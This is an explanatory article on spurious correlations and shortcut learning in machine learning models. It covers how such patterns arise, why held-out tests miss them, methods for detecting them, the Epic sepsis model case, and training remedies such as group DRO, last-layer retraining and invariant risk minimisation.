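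Invariance is also too strict for symptoms, as a worked example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. A cause X₁ influences the target Y, which influences an effect X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ itself also has variance σ². The best linear prediction from both features is

Ŷ = X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ σ² / (σ² + 1)

The weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where it is 20. Because the weights vary, the only invariant rule that predicts anything is Ŷ = X₁. But when σ² is 10, that rule has a mean squared error of 10, while the rule that also uses X₂ has an error of 0.91. Dropping X₂ therefore makes the error eleven times as large to avoid a small change in the weights. Dropping it helps only if something breaks the link between X₂ and Y. For example, if a faulty instrument records X₂ as a million, the prediction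 that uses it will be off by about 900,000. Zuo and Wang (2026) similarly conclude in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that non-causal features standing in for unmeasured causes improve predictions while the link is stable but can harm them when it shifts, so some methods keep these features only where they help.

A pattern can be invariant across every environment tested and still be spurious. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models using the approach of published COVID-19 detectors and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts. The models could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at any of the hospitals, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative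 images in much the same way in both datasets. None of these is a sign of lung disease, but any of them would count as invariant if its link to the diagnosis held in every environment tested. A counterfactual test is more direct. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

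The asthma pattern is harder to classify because whether it is a fault depends on its use. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep it, since asthma patients will go on getting fast, intensive treatment. A hospital deciding whom to treat at home should not. The most useful question is therefore whether the pattern holds in all the settings where the system is used, including any that the system's own advice creates, such as a hospital that has begun sending asthma patients home. (One could also call this a wrong target. The model predicted death under the usual care, and the hospital needed to know the risk without it.)

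### Overfitting, confounding, leakage and unfairness

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training cases that do not recur even in new cases from the same distribution. If it memorises the street numbers of buildings that burned, it will perform poorly on held-out cases. Testing on held-out images from the same hospitals does not reveal a model's reliance on hospital marks, because the marks recur in every new image from those hospitals. Zech and colleagues measured all their results on held-out images and still found a gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

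Spurious patterns can come from confounding, in which a third factor influences both the feature and the target. They can also come from selection. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will appear to go with high ratings. The target can also produce the feature, as when a fire brings a crew with a camera at night. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats this as a separate process and notes that such a cue can predict the target better than the genuine evidence does.

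The night photographs are also an example of leakage, which occurs when a feature records the answer or somebody's reaction to it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model meant to detect collapsed lungs may learn to find the tube instead. It could do well at every hospital and still miss emergency patients whom nobody has treated yet. A subtler leak appeared in the pneumonia data, where most patients had a zero for blood urea, often because nobody had measured it. Caruana and colleagues' model gave unmeasured patients a lower risk. Doctors probably do not order the test for people who look healthy, so the zero partly records a doctor's opinion. If the hospital ran the model before a doctor had seen anyone, every patient would have a zero. To find leaks, builders can check whether each feature will have the same value when the system must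 produce its score.

An accurate and stable pattern can still be unfair. If landlords in one district neglect their wiring, the address may predict fires for years. The city can reasonably send more inspectors there, but an insurer that charges the tenants more makes them pay for their landlords' neglect. Accuracy tests cannot settle whether that is acceptable. Spuriousness and unfairness do overlap mathematically. Veitch and colleagues show that when Z is a characteristic such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same condition as counterfactual fairness. Depending on the causal structure, it implies either that scores are independent of Z overall (demographic parity) or that they are independent of Z among people with the same outcome (equalised odds). They leave open the ethical question of whether this is the right standard of fairness.

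### Why held-out tests miss spurious patterns

The argument against relying on an ordinary held-out test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders split their cases at random, so the training and test cases come from the same distribution.
2. The pattern holds in that distribution, so it also holds in the test cases, apart from chance variation.
3. The test score depends only on how well the predictions match the outcomes, and not on which features produced them.
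4. A model that uses the pattern will therefore score as well as one that does not, or better, and the score cannot show which is which.

Suppose the city sets aside half its archive for testing, with 60 buildings that burned and 440 that did not. One model flags buildings with dark photographs and another flags visible faults in the wiring. Each raises 44 false alarms, but the darkness model catches 54 of the 60 fires and the wiring model catches 42, so the developers choose the darkness model. The following year, the city runs both models on photographs that inspectors took before any fire. One in ten of these happens to be dark, so the darkness model catches only about 6 of every 60 fires, while the wiring model still catches 42.

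The first premise describes a choice that builders make. Arjovsky and colleagues point to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. The shuffling discarded the information about which patterns vary from writer to writer. Builders often use a further set of held-out cases, called validation data, to choose between versions of a model. Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that these cases often contain the same spurious links, so choosing between versions does not remove them either.

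D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that such models can behave very differently in use, even when they differ only in the random seed used for training. The stars and moons are a small example, because shape, position and the number of white pixels each separate the two, and no test on similar pictures can show which of these a network uses.

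The argument applies to an average score on a random split. Holding out a whole hospital or year removes the first premise, and reporting errors by group can reveal failures that the average hides. The darkness model is right about 90% of the held-out buildings but wrong about all 50 exceptions, which are 6 burned buildings with bright photographs and 44 unburned buildings with dark ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures reliance on a spurious cue as the error rate in the worst group minus the average error rate, which here is 100% − 10%, or 90 percentage points. But somebody has to think of grouping the buildings by brightness, and some datasets contain no exceptions. For example, the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues examined had learned from data in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another.

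### Whether more data would dilute the pattern

A spurious link does not fade just because the dataset is large. In a million photographs taken under the city's old routine, 90% of the burned buildings and 10% of the others would still be dark. More varied data can weaken the link. Suppose the city adds an equally large archive from a second city, where half of all photographs are dark whether or not the building burned. The shares become 70% and 30%, so darkness is a weaker cue, but it still helps separate burned buildings from the others in the combined data.

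Combining data from different sources can also create a spurious cue. Zech and colleagues assembled training data from equal numbers of Mount Sinai and NIH patients, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Which hospital an image came from doesn't help a model predict pneumonia within either hospital's data, but it does when the data are combined with different pneumonia rates.

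The same study contains some evidence for the objection. The model trained on all the images from both hospitals, with their natural rates of pneumonia, scored 0.815 in Indiana, while models trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756. Training on more varied images may have helped in Indiana, even though the shortcut inflated the model's score at the hospitals it was trained on. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the margins of error overlap.

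There is better evidence that careful data collection reduces spurious patterns than that larger datasets do. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, used models that were each designed to detect one kind of artefact. They found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast are only two kinds of artefact, however. DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset from hospitals in a single Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it still did badly on images from other sources.

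More recent systems have the same weakness. *Spurious Tool Use* trained AI agents on factual questions, which they typically answered by searching the web, and on mathematics problems, which required running code. The factual questions included meaningless formatting. When the researchers added this formatting to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web. As with the two hospitals, combining data from two sources made an irrelevant difference between them useful for prediction.

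The best evidence on the other side comes from comparisons of training methods. Zuo and Wang cite several in which models restricted to causal or invariant features often did no better than ordinary models trained on all features, even in settings quite unlike the training data. Many non-causal links are evidently stable enough to be useful. But they also cite an argument that many of these benchmarks favour ordinary training because the spurious links still hold in the settings they test. A good result on such a benchmark is little evidence that a model will work in a hospital whose technicians use a different metal token.

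## How to find spurious patterns

A random split hides these patterns, so the simplest remedy is to split the data by where it came from. The invented city's builders keep one of its five districts out of training, test the model there, and repeat this for each district. If the AUROC is 0.90 on a random split but 0.70 in the held-out districts, the model has probably learned something that does not carry over. The builders don't have to guess the pattern beforehand, and the only extra information they need is which district each case came from. But this test misses any pattern that all the districts share, such as night photographs if crews in every district take them.

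A US Air Force test in the early 2020s showed how far performance can fall in a new environment. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental target-recognition program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The program was right only about 25% of the time on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The 90% in the title was the program's confidence in these answers, not its measured accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the test does not show which caused the failure. The program may have relied on a spurious pattern, or it may never have learned what a missile looks like from above.

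A lower AUROC can also reflect a different mix of cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its AUROC was 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department. Most of the other patients had gone home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the septic patients. A hospital that used the model only for admitted patients would see the lower figure even if the model had learned no spurious patterns.

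### Searching for groups of errors

When all the data come from one environment, builders can look for groups of cases in which the model does unusually badly. Slice discovery software automates this search. It describes each held-out case by a list of numbers, usually ones that a neural network computes on the way to its answer, and groups cases that have similar numbers and similar errors. It then ranks these groups, or slices, by error rate. A person examines the worst slices and tries to work out what the cases in each have in common.

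The darkness model makes 50 errors on the city's held-out photographs. It misclassifies 45% of the dark photographs but only 1.5% of the bright ones, so a slice made up mostly of dark photographs should come near the top of the list. The search would find nothing if the archive contained no exceptions to the link between darkness and fire.

Searching many groups also produces false leads. When the overall error rate is 10%, a random group of 20 buildings has five or more errors about 4.3% of the time, so a search through 1,000 such groups will turn up about 43 by chance. Developers therefore need new cases to confirm that a suspicious group has a high error rate. Even if it does, the errors may come from hard cases, such as buildings whose wiring is out of sight, rather than from a spurious pattern.

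### Sorting heat maps

Attribution methods divide a model's score among the parts of its input. For an image, the result is a heat map that shows how much each pixel contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it:

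Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive shares of 4 and 2. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score.

Thousands of heat maps are too many to study one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to sort them. The software computes a heat map for every image in a category and shrinks the maps to the same size. It then links each map to the ones most like it and looks for clusters with many links inside them and few between them. A large jump between successive eigenvalues of a matrix that records these links is a sign of well-separated clusters and indicates how many there are. A person then looks at a few maps from each cluster.

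The researchers applied this to a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs and an older type of image classifier that was very good at recognising horses. The horse photographs fell into four clusters. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, they highlighted a line of text in the corner that gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this watermark.

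The analysis also found a cue that people had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the borders that software had added to make the photographs square. In aeroplane pictures these borders were mostly plain blue, like the sky.

The method requires access to the model's internals, and someone has to judge whether each cluster makes sense. It works best when the cue is in a particular part of the image. A heat map of one of the city's night photographs might highlight the whole image or just the area around the windows. An inspector couldn't tell from either that the model was responding to darkness.

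### Changing the cue

The most direct test of a suspected cue is a counterfactual edit, which changes the cue and leaves everything else alone. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the watermark out of horse photographs, the older classifier's scores for "horse" fell sharply, while those of a neural network trained on the same collection barely changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

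Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this kind of edit into a score. If c is the answer that the cue goes with in the training data, the score is

P(answer = c after adding the cue | answer ≠ c before)

Suppose the city's model leaves 200 daytime photographs unflagged. The builders darken all of them, and the model now flags 176, for a score of 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue they tested.

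An edit tests only the cue that the tester thought of, and it may change more than intended. Darkening a photograph can hide frayed wiring, a defect that should affect the score. Cutting out a watermark leaves a patch that may itself be unusual. To account for this kind of problem, DeGrave and colleagues compared the effect of swapping X-ray markers with the effect of swapping random patches.

A negative control, an input that should carry no signal, can reveal a cue before anyone suspects it. The city's builders could crop every photograph to a strip of sky and train a model on the strips alone. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5, but in this archive it would be about 0.90, because darkness alone correctly sorts 90% of the burned buildings and 90% of the others. This shows that the archive contains a cue. To find out whether the main model uses it, the builders have to alter the sky and see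 whether that model's score changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did the equivalent with the aeroplanes and found that changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

A control of this kind misses cues on the building itself, such as windows boarded up after a fire. It can also raise a false alarm if the supposedly empty part contains real evidence. For example, a strip that includes the house next door may show that the whole street is neglected.

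### Can heat maps reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that heat maps expose shortcuts that accuracy tests miss, and the horse photographs support this claim. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the approach still works when the tester does not know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They had trained the models themselves, so they knew which ones relied on each cue, and they compared the explanations that several methods produced for these models.

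The heat maps highlighted the tag when an image contained it and the tester knew about it, but they gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the model when the tester had only images without the tag. The methods also worked poorly for the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

Heat maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, the simplest method's maps scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so someone looking at those maps could not have told which model was faulty.

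The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. People who were not warned about a possible cue gave the faulty model a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw an explanation, which was still not a rejection. Among people who were warned, only those using a concept-based method rejected the model, giving it a median of 2. That method measures how much a concept, which the user defines with example images, affects the model's answer.

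The two sets of findings are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues did not test spectral relevance analysis, which examines the whole collection, including the images that contain the cue. Their hardest test gave people only images without it. But the false alarms matter for any method that relies on heat maps, so it is sensible to treat a highlighted watermark as a suspicion and confirm it by editing the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unsuspected cues, judging by how much they differ between models with and without a spurious cue, but a hospital that has bought one model has no clean version to compare it with.

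Newer tools for large language models try to find spurious patterns without testers having to suspect a particular cue first. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, and researchers label each one by looking at the text that activates it most. A tester can list the components that contributed most to an answer and switch one off to see whether the answer changes, which amounts to a counterfactual edit inside the model. This can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, whereas the concept-based method requires testers to define the cue first. But a person still has to recognise the cue as spurious, and a label based on a few examples can be wrong.

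### Comparing sensitivity across environments

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, point out that genuine and spurious features can look equally important within a single environment. Their method, the normalised sensitivity ratio, therefore compares a finished model's behaviour across several. It takes a case x from environment e, replaces the value of feature j with one drawn at random from a reference environment, and measures how far the model's output f moves:

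Sⱼ(e) = E[ |f(x with feature j replaced) − f(x)| ]

The ratio is the variance of this quantity across the other environments, divided by its squared mean:

NSRⱼ = Var[Sⱼ(e)] / (mean of Sⱼ(e))²

Suppose one of the city's districts is the reference. Replacing the brightness of a photograph moves the score by an average of 2, 4, 4 and 6 points in the other four districts, which gives a ratio of about 0.17. Replacing the sprinkler field moves it by 3 points in each district, which gives a ratio of zero. The method would classify brightness as spurious and sprinklers as genuine.

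This works only under strict assumptions:

- There are at least three environments.
- The genuine features have the same distribution in all of them and the same relation to the outcome.
- The average values of the spurious features differ between environments, and the environments lie at unequal distances from the reference. (If one district's photographs are darker than the reference and another's are brighter by the same amount, the ratio is zero.)
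- The differences are at least about as large as the ordinary variation within an environment. When they are small, halving them divides the ratio by about 16.

Given these conditions, Vlontzos and colleagues prove that in a linear model the ratio is zero for every genuine feature and positive for every spurious one. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, which cancels out of the ratio, so the result depends only on how the feature's values differ between environments. The researchers count this as an advantage, because the method can detect a spurious feature even if its weight is small. But it is also a weakness, because the ratio will flag a building's age if one district has older buildings, even though age may be a real cause of fires. And if every district has the same share of dark photographs but only some crews take them after fires, brightness gets a ratio of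 zero even though it is spurious.

The method separated the features perfectly in simulated data that met the conditions. On real records of bicycle hire, its top seven features included six of the eight that the researchers considered causal. Seven features picked at random from the twelve would include 4.7 on average. Temperature, one of the eight, differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments, which breaks the second assumption. The result is modest, so the ratio is better suited to choosing which features to edit first than to ruling out that any of them is spurious.

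### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes patient-record software used by many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. A warning is most useful before a doctor has noticed the problem. But doctors who already suspect sepsis order blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, and these orders enter the record. Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Such inputs would be a form of leakage, like the chest tubes that reveal a collapsed lung.

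Wiens and other researchers tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), using 77,582 stays at the university's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score the model had given before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. An alert here means a score of 6 or more, the hospital's own threshold.

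| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases with an alert | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for a relevant test or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. Up to that point, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

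Part of the last drop may have come from a lack of data, since the typical record of a patient with sepsis held 22 clinical orders at the time of the first relevant one and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so very roughly 0.06 of Epic's loss may reflect reliance on the orders. Whatever the cause, the score would not have helped a doctor who had not yet suspected sepsis.

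Epic told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical settings and published findings that it benefited patients. Dutta and colleagues cite one such before-and-after study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases.

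Results from other hospitals were also weak. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the first model, covering 922,754 hospital stays, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. In one of the studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The pooled estimate uses Kamran and colleagues' 0.62, not their 0.47, so it does not measure how well the model did before doctors acted. Sepsis models can perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found that Duke University's Sepsis Watch had an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites in a community health system.

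In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis by saying that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models. The spokesperson said that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that validation and largely supports Epic. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 between the four systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors' first relevant order. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The older studies still matter because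 more than 100 organisations were still using the first model in August 2025.

Doctors at those four systems could see the new model's alerts, which may have influenced their orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the new model in shadow mode at Mass General Brigham's hospitals in the Boston area. Using the definition of sepsis on which the model was trained, they report no loss of performance before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their version of the definition dates sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so the scores they counted for septic patients already came from before those orders. A definition based on vital signs and failing organs provides a better test, and with it the AUROC fell only slightly.

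Lactate orders are still a concern. In Dutta and colleagues' study, counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, though a separate measure of precision rose, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed. When Wong and colleagues applied the same restriction, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.02. The new model probably depends much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but these two results don't establish how much it still gains from lactate orders.

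A model's measured performance can depend as much on how researchers count its scores as on when they stop counting. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a new sepsis model without local adaptation on 31,951 stays at three hospitals. When they used only the highest score from each stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the model hour by hour, as staff would experience it, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

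## How to stop a model from relying on a spurious pattern

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, which can favour a spurious pattern even when a better one is available. Suppose the invented city has an archive of 1,000 past cases in which darkness is an even stronger cue than before. Darkness matches the outcome in 950 cases (a dark photograph and a fire, or a bright photograph and no fire) and fails to match it in the other 50. A model that uses only darkness is wrong in 5% of all cases, including all 50 exceptions. A model that uses hazards in the building, such as frayed wiring, is wrong in 10% of the 950 cases and 10% of the 50 exceptions.

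| Measure of error | Darkness model | Hazard model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 5% | 10% |
| Average of the two groups, with equal weight | 50% | 10% |
| Error in the worse group | 100% | 10% |

Builders who go by the average over all cases will choose the darkness model, and builders who use either of the other measures will choose the hazard model. The hazard model scores better once exceptions carry more than 10% of the total weight, so the weights need not be equal. Reaching that threshold means counting each exception a little more than twice. Likewise, if exceptions make up less than 10% of next year's cases, the darkness model will make fewer mistakes. Giving up the cue is therefore worthwhile only if the builders expect exceptions to become more common or consider errors on them more serious.

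### Giving rare groups more weight

Builders need a group label for each case to use the group measures in training. They usually define groups by combining the outcome and the cue, which gives the city four groups: burned and dark, burned and bright, unburned and dark, and unburned and bright.

Group reweighting multiplies the loss on each case, which is the training penalty for a poor prediction, by a weight that is larger for rarer groups:

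minimise Σ p_g w_g L_g, with w_g = 1 / p_g

Here p_g is the share of group g in the training data and L_g is the model's average loss on that group. If the city splits the cases into two groups, 950 ordinary cases and 50 exceptions, the weights are about 1.05 and 20, so each exception counts as much as 19 ordinary cases. Sampling both groups equally often during training has much the same effect.

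Some groups are harder to predict than others, so equal weights do not guarantee equal errors. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max over g of L_g

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to do this. Each group starts with a share of influence, q_g, and the software repeats three steps:

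1. It draws a training case and computes the model's loss on it.
2. It multiplies the share of that case's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the shares to add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that case, by an amount proportional to the group's share.

Suppose the darkness model has a loss of 0 on ordinary cases and 1 on exceptions, and both groups start with a share of 0.5. With a step size of 1, drawing one case from each group changes the shares to 0.27 for ordinary cases and 0.73 for exceptions. The exceptions then have more influence until the model improves on them.

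Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Group DRO was unreliable with the usual training settings. A large network can memorise the rare cases, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves the method nothing to correct. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, remedied this. When the penalty on large weights was 10,000 times its usual size, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% with group DRO and 21.3% with ordinary training.

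The researchers then tuned each method separately and also tested them on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, average accuracy | MultiNLI, worst group |
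|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Group reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Reweighting was nearly as good as group DRO on Waterbirds but worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, apparently because it gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others.

### Retraining only the last layer

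A network that relies on a spurious cue may still have learned the genuine features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds, then tested it on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A second network, whose training images included no exceptions to the pattern, scored 38.4% and 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

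The last layer of such a network is a weighted sum of features φ that the earlier layers compute from the image x:

score = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore train the network on all the data, discard the weights w, and fit new ones on a small set of cases in which every group is equally common, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Refitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas tuning group DRO means training the whole network several times. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The balanced set should contain only cases the network has not trained on, since it may have memorised the others.

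Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned. In one of the researchers' own tests, each image showed an easy handwritten digit above a harder picture of a car or truck. When the digit matched the answer in every training image, the network learned too little about the vehicles for retraining to reach high accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve performance on the worst group, but the models remain susceptible to spurious cues.

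### Keeping only the links that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires the environment of each case instead of its group. The city already has this information if it treats its districts as environments, and nobody has to name the cue. The idea, from Arjovsky and colleagues, is to find features for which the same final weights are best in every environment. Their practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

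minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the average error in environment e, f is the model's prediction, w is a multiplier applied to every prediction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If slightly larger or smaller predictions would reduce the error in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero and the model is penalized.

Suppose darkness matches the outcome in 90% of cases in one district and 80% in another of the same size, while frayed wiring matches it in 85% of cases in both. In the combined data, each cue matches the outcome in 85% of cases. With fires and cues coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.8 times darkness in the first district and 0.6 times darkness in the second. A single multiplier of 0.7 is too small in the first district and too large in the second, so it incurs a penalty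 in both. For wiring, 0.7 is the best multiplier in both districts, so there is no penalty.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear setting, IRM finds the right features if the training environments outnumber the features whose link to the target varies. Otherwise the result still relies on the varying features. With five districts, the city could therefore deal with at most four such features, but photographs vary in brightness, angle, season, camera and much else. The proofs already assume unlimited data from each environment, so more cases from the same five districts would not help.

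Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a non-linear model can very nearly satisfy the penalty and behave almost perfectly in the training environments, yet act like an ordinarily trained model in environments that differ enough from them. If the spurious links are reversed there, nearly all its predictions will be wrong.

Early practical results were also disappointing. Delzer and Bender cite several benchmark studies with mixed results, some of which found that ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. These studies include Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2021 work, which introduced DomainBed, a set of standard tests for models in unfamiliar environments.

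### Breaking the cue in the data or the model

Builders who know the cue can break its link with the outcome by adding edited cases, a form of data augmentation. The city could copy every photograph, reverse the copy's brightness and keep the recorded outcome. Darkness would then match the outcome in only 1,000 of the 2,000 photographs, so the darkness model's error would rise to 50%. The hazard model's error would stay at 10%, provided that the wiring is still visible in the edited copies. The method needs no group labels, but it corrects only for the cue that the builders edit.

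Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the faulty model to find the edits. Software changes each image just enough to reverse the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the software has only darkened a safe building, the expert labels the new image safe, and the model's builders add it to the training data. Such images are exceptions to the spurious pattern, so CFKD can work even when the archive has none. It requires software that can make realistic edits and an expert who can judge them.

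An interpretable model may allow a more direct repair. If the model adds up points for each feature, with three for a dark photograph and two for frayed wiring, an editor can set the points for darkness to zero. This requires neither group labels nor retraining, but the remaining points may be wrong. Training set wiring at two points while darkness was helping to predict many of the fires, so wiring may need more. Refitting the model can correct this, but if the records include the time of each photograph, the refitted model may give points for evening hours instead of darkness.

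Deleting a false pattern also does not supply the true one. If an editor removed the points that the pneumonia model subtracts for asthma, someone would still have to decide how many points asthma should add to the risk, because the hospital data do not show how patients with asthma would have fared without intensive care.

### Working without group labels

Reweighting and group DRO need a group label for every training case, and last-layer retraining needs labels for its balanced set. These labels are often missing because nobody recorded or suspected the cue. Builders can then train twice, treating the first model's errors as members of a rare group and giving them more weight when training a second model. This works perfectly for the darkness model, since its errors are exactly the 50 exceptions. A more typical model's errors also include hard cases and wrong records, which then get extra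 weight too. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, one such method, Just Train Twice, reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO.

Even that result depended on some group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field, including those that train without group labels, use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. A builder with no group labels will probably get worse results than the published ones.

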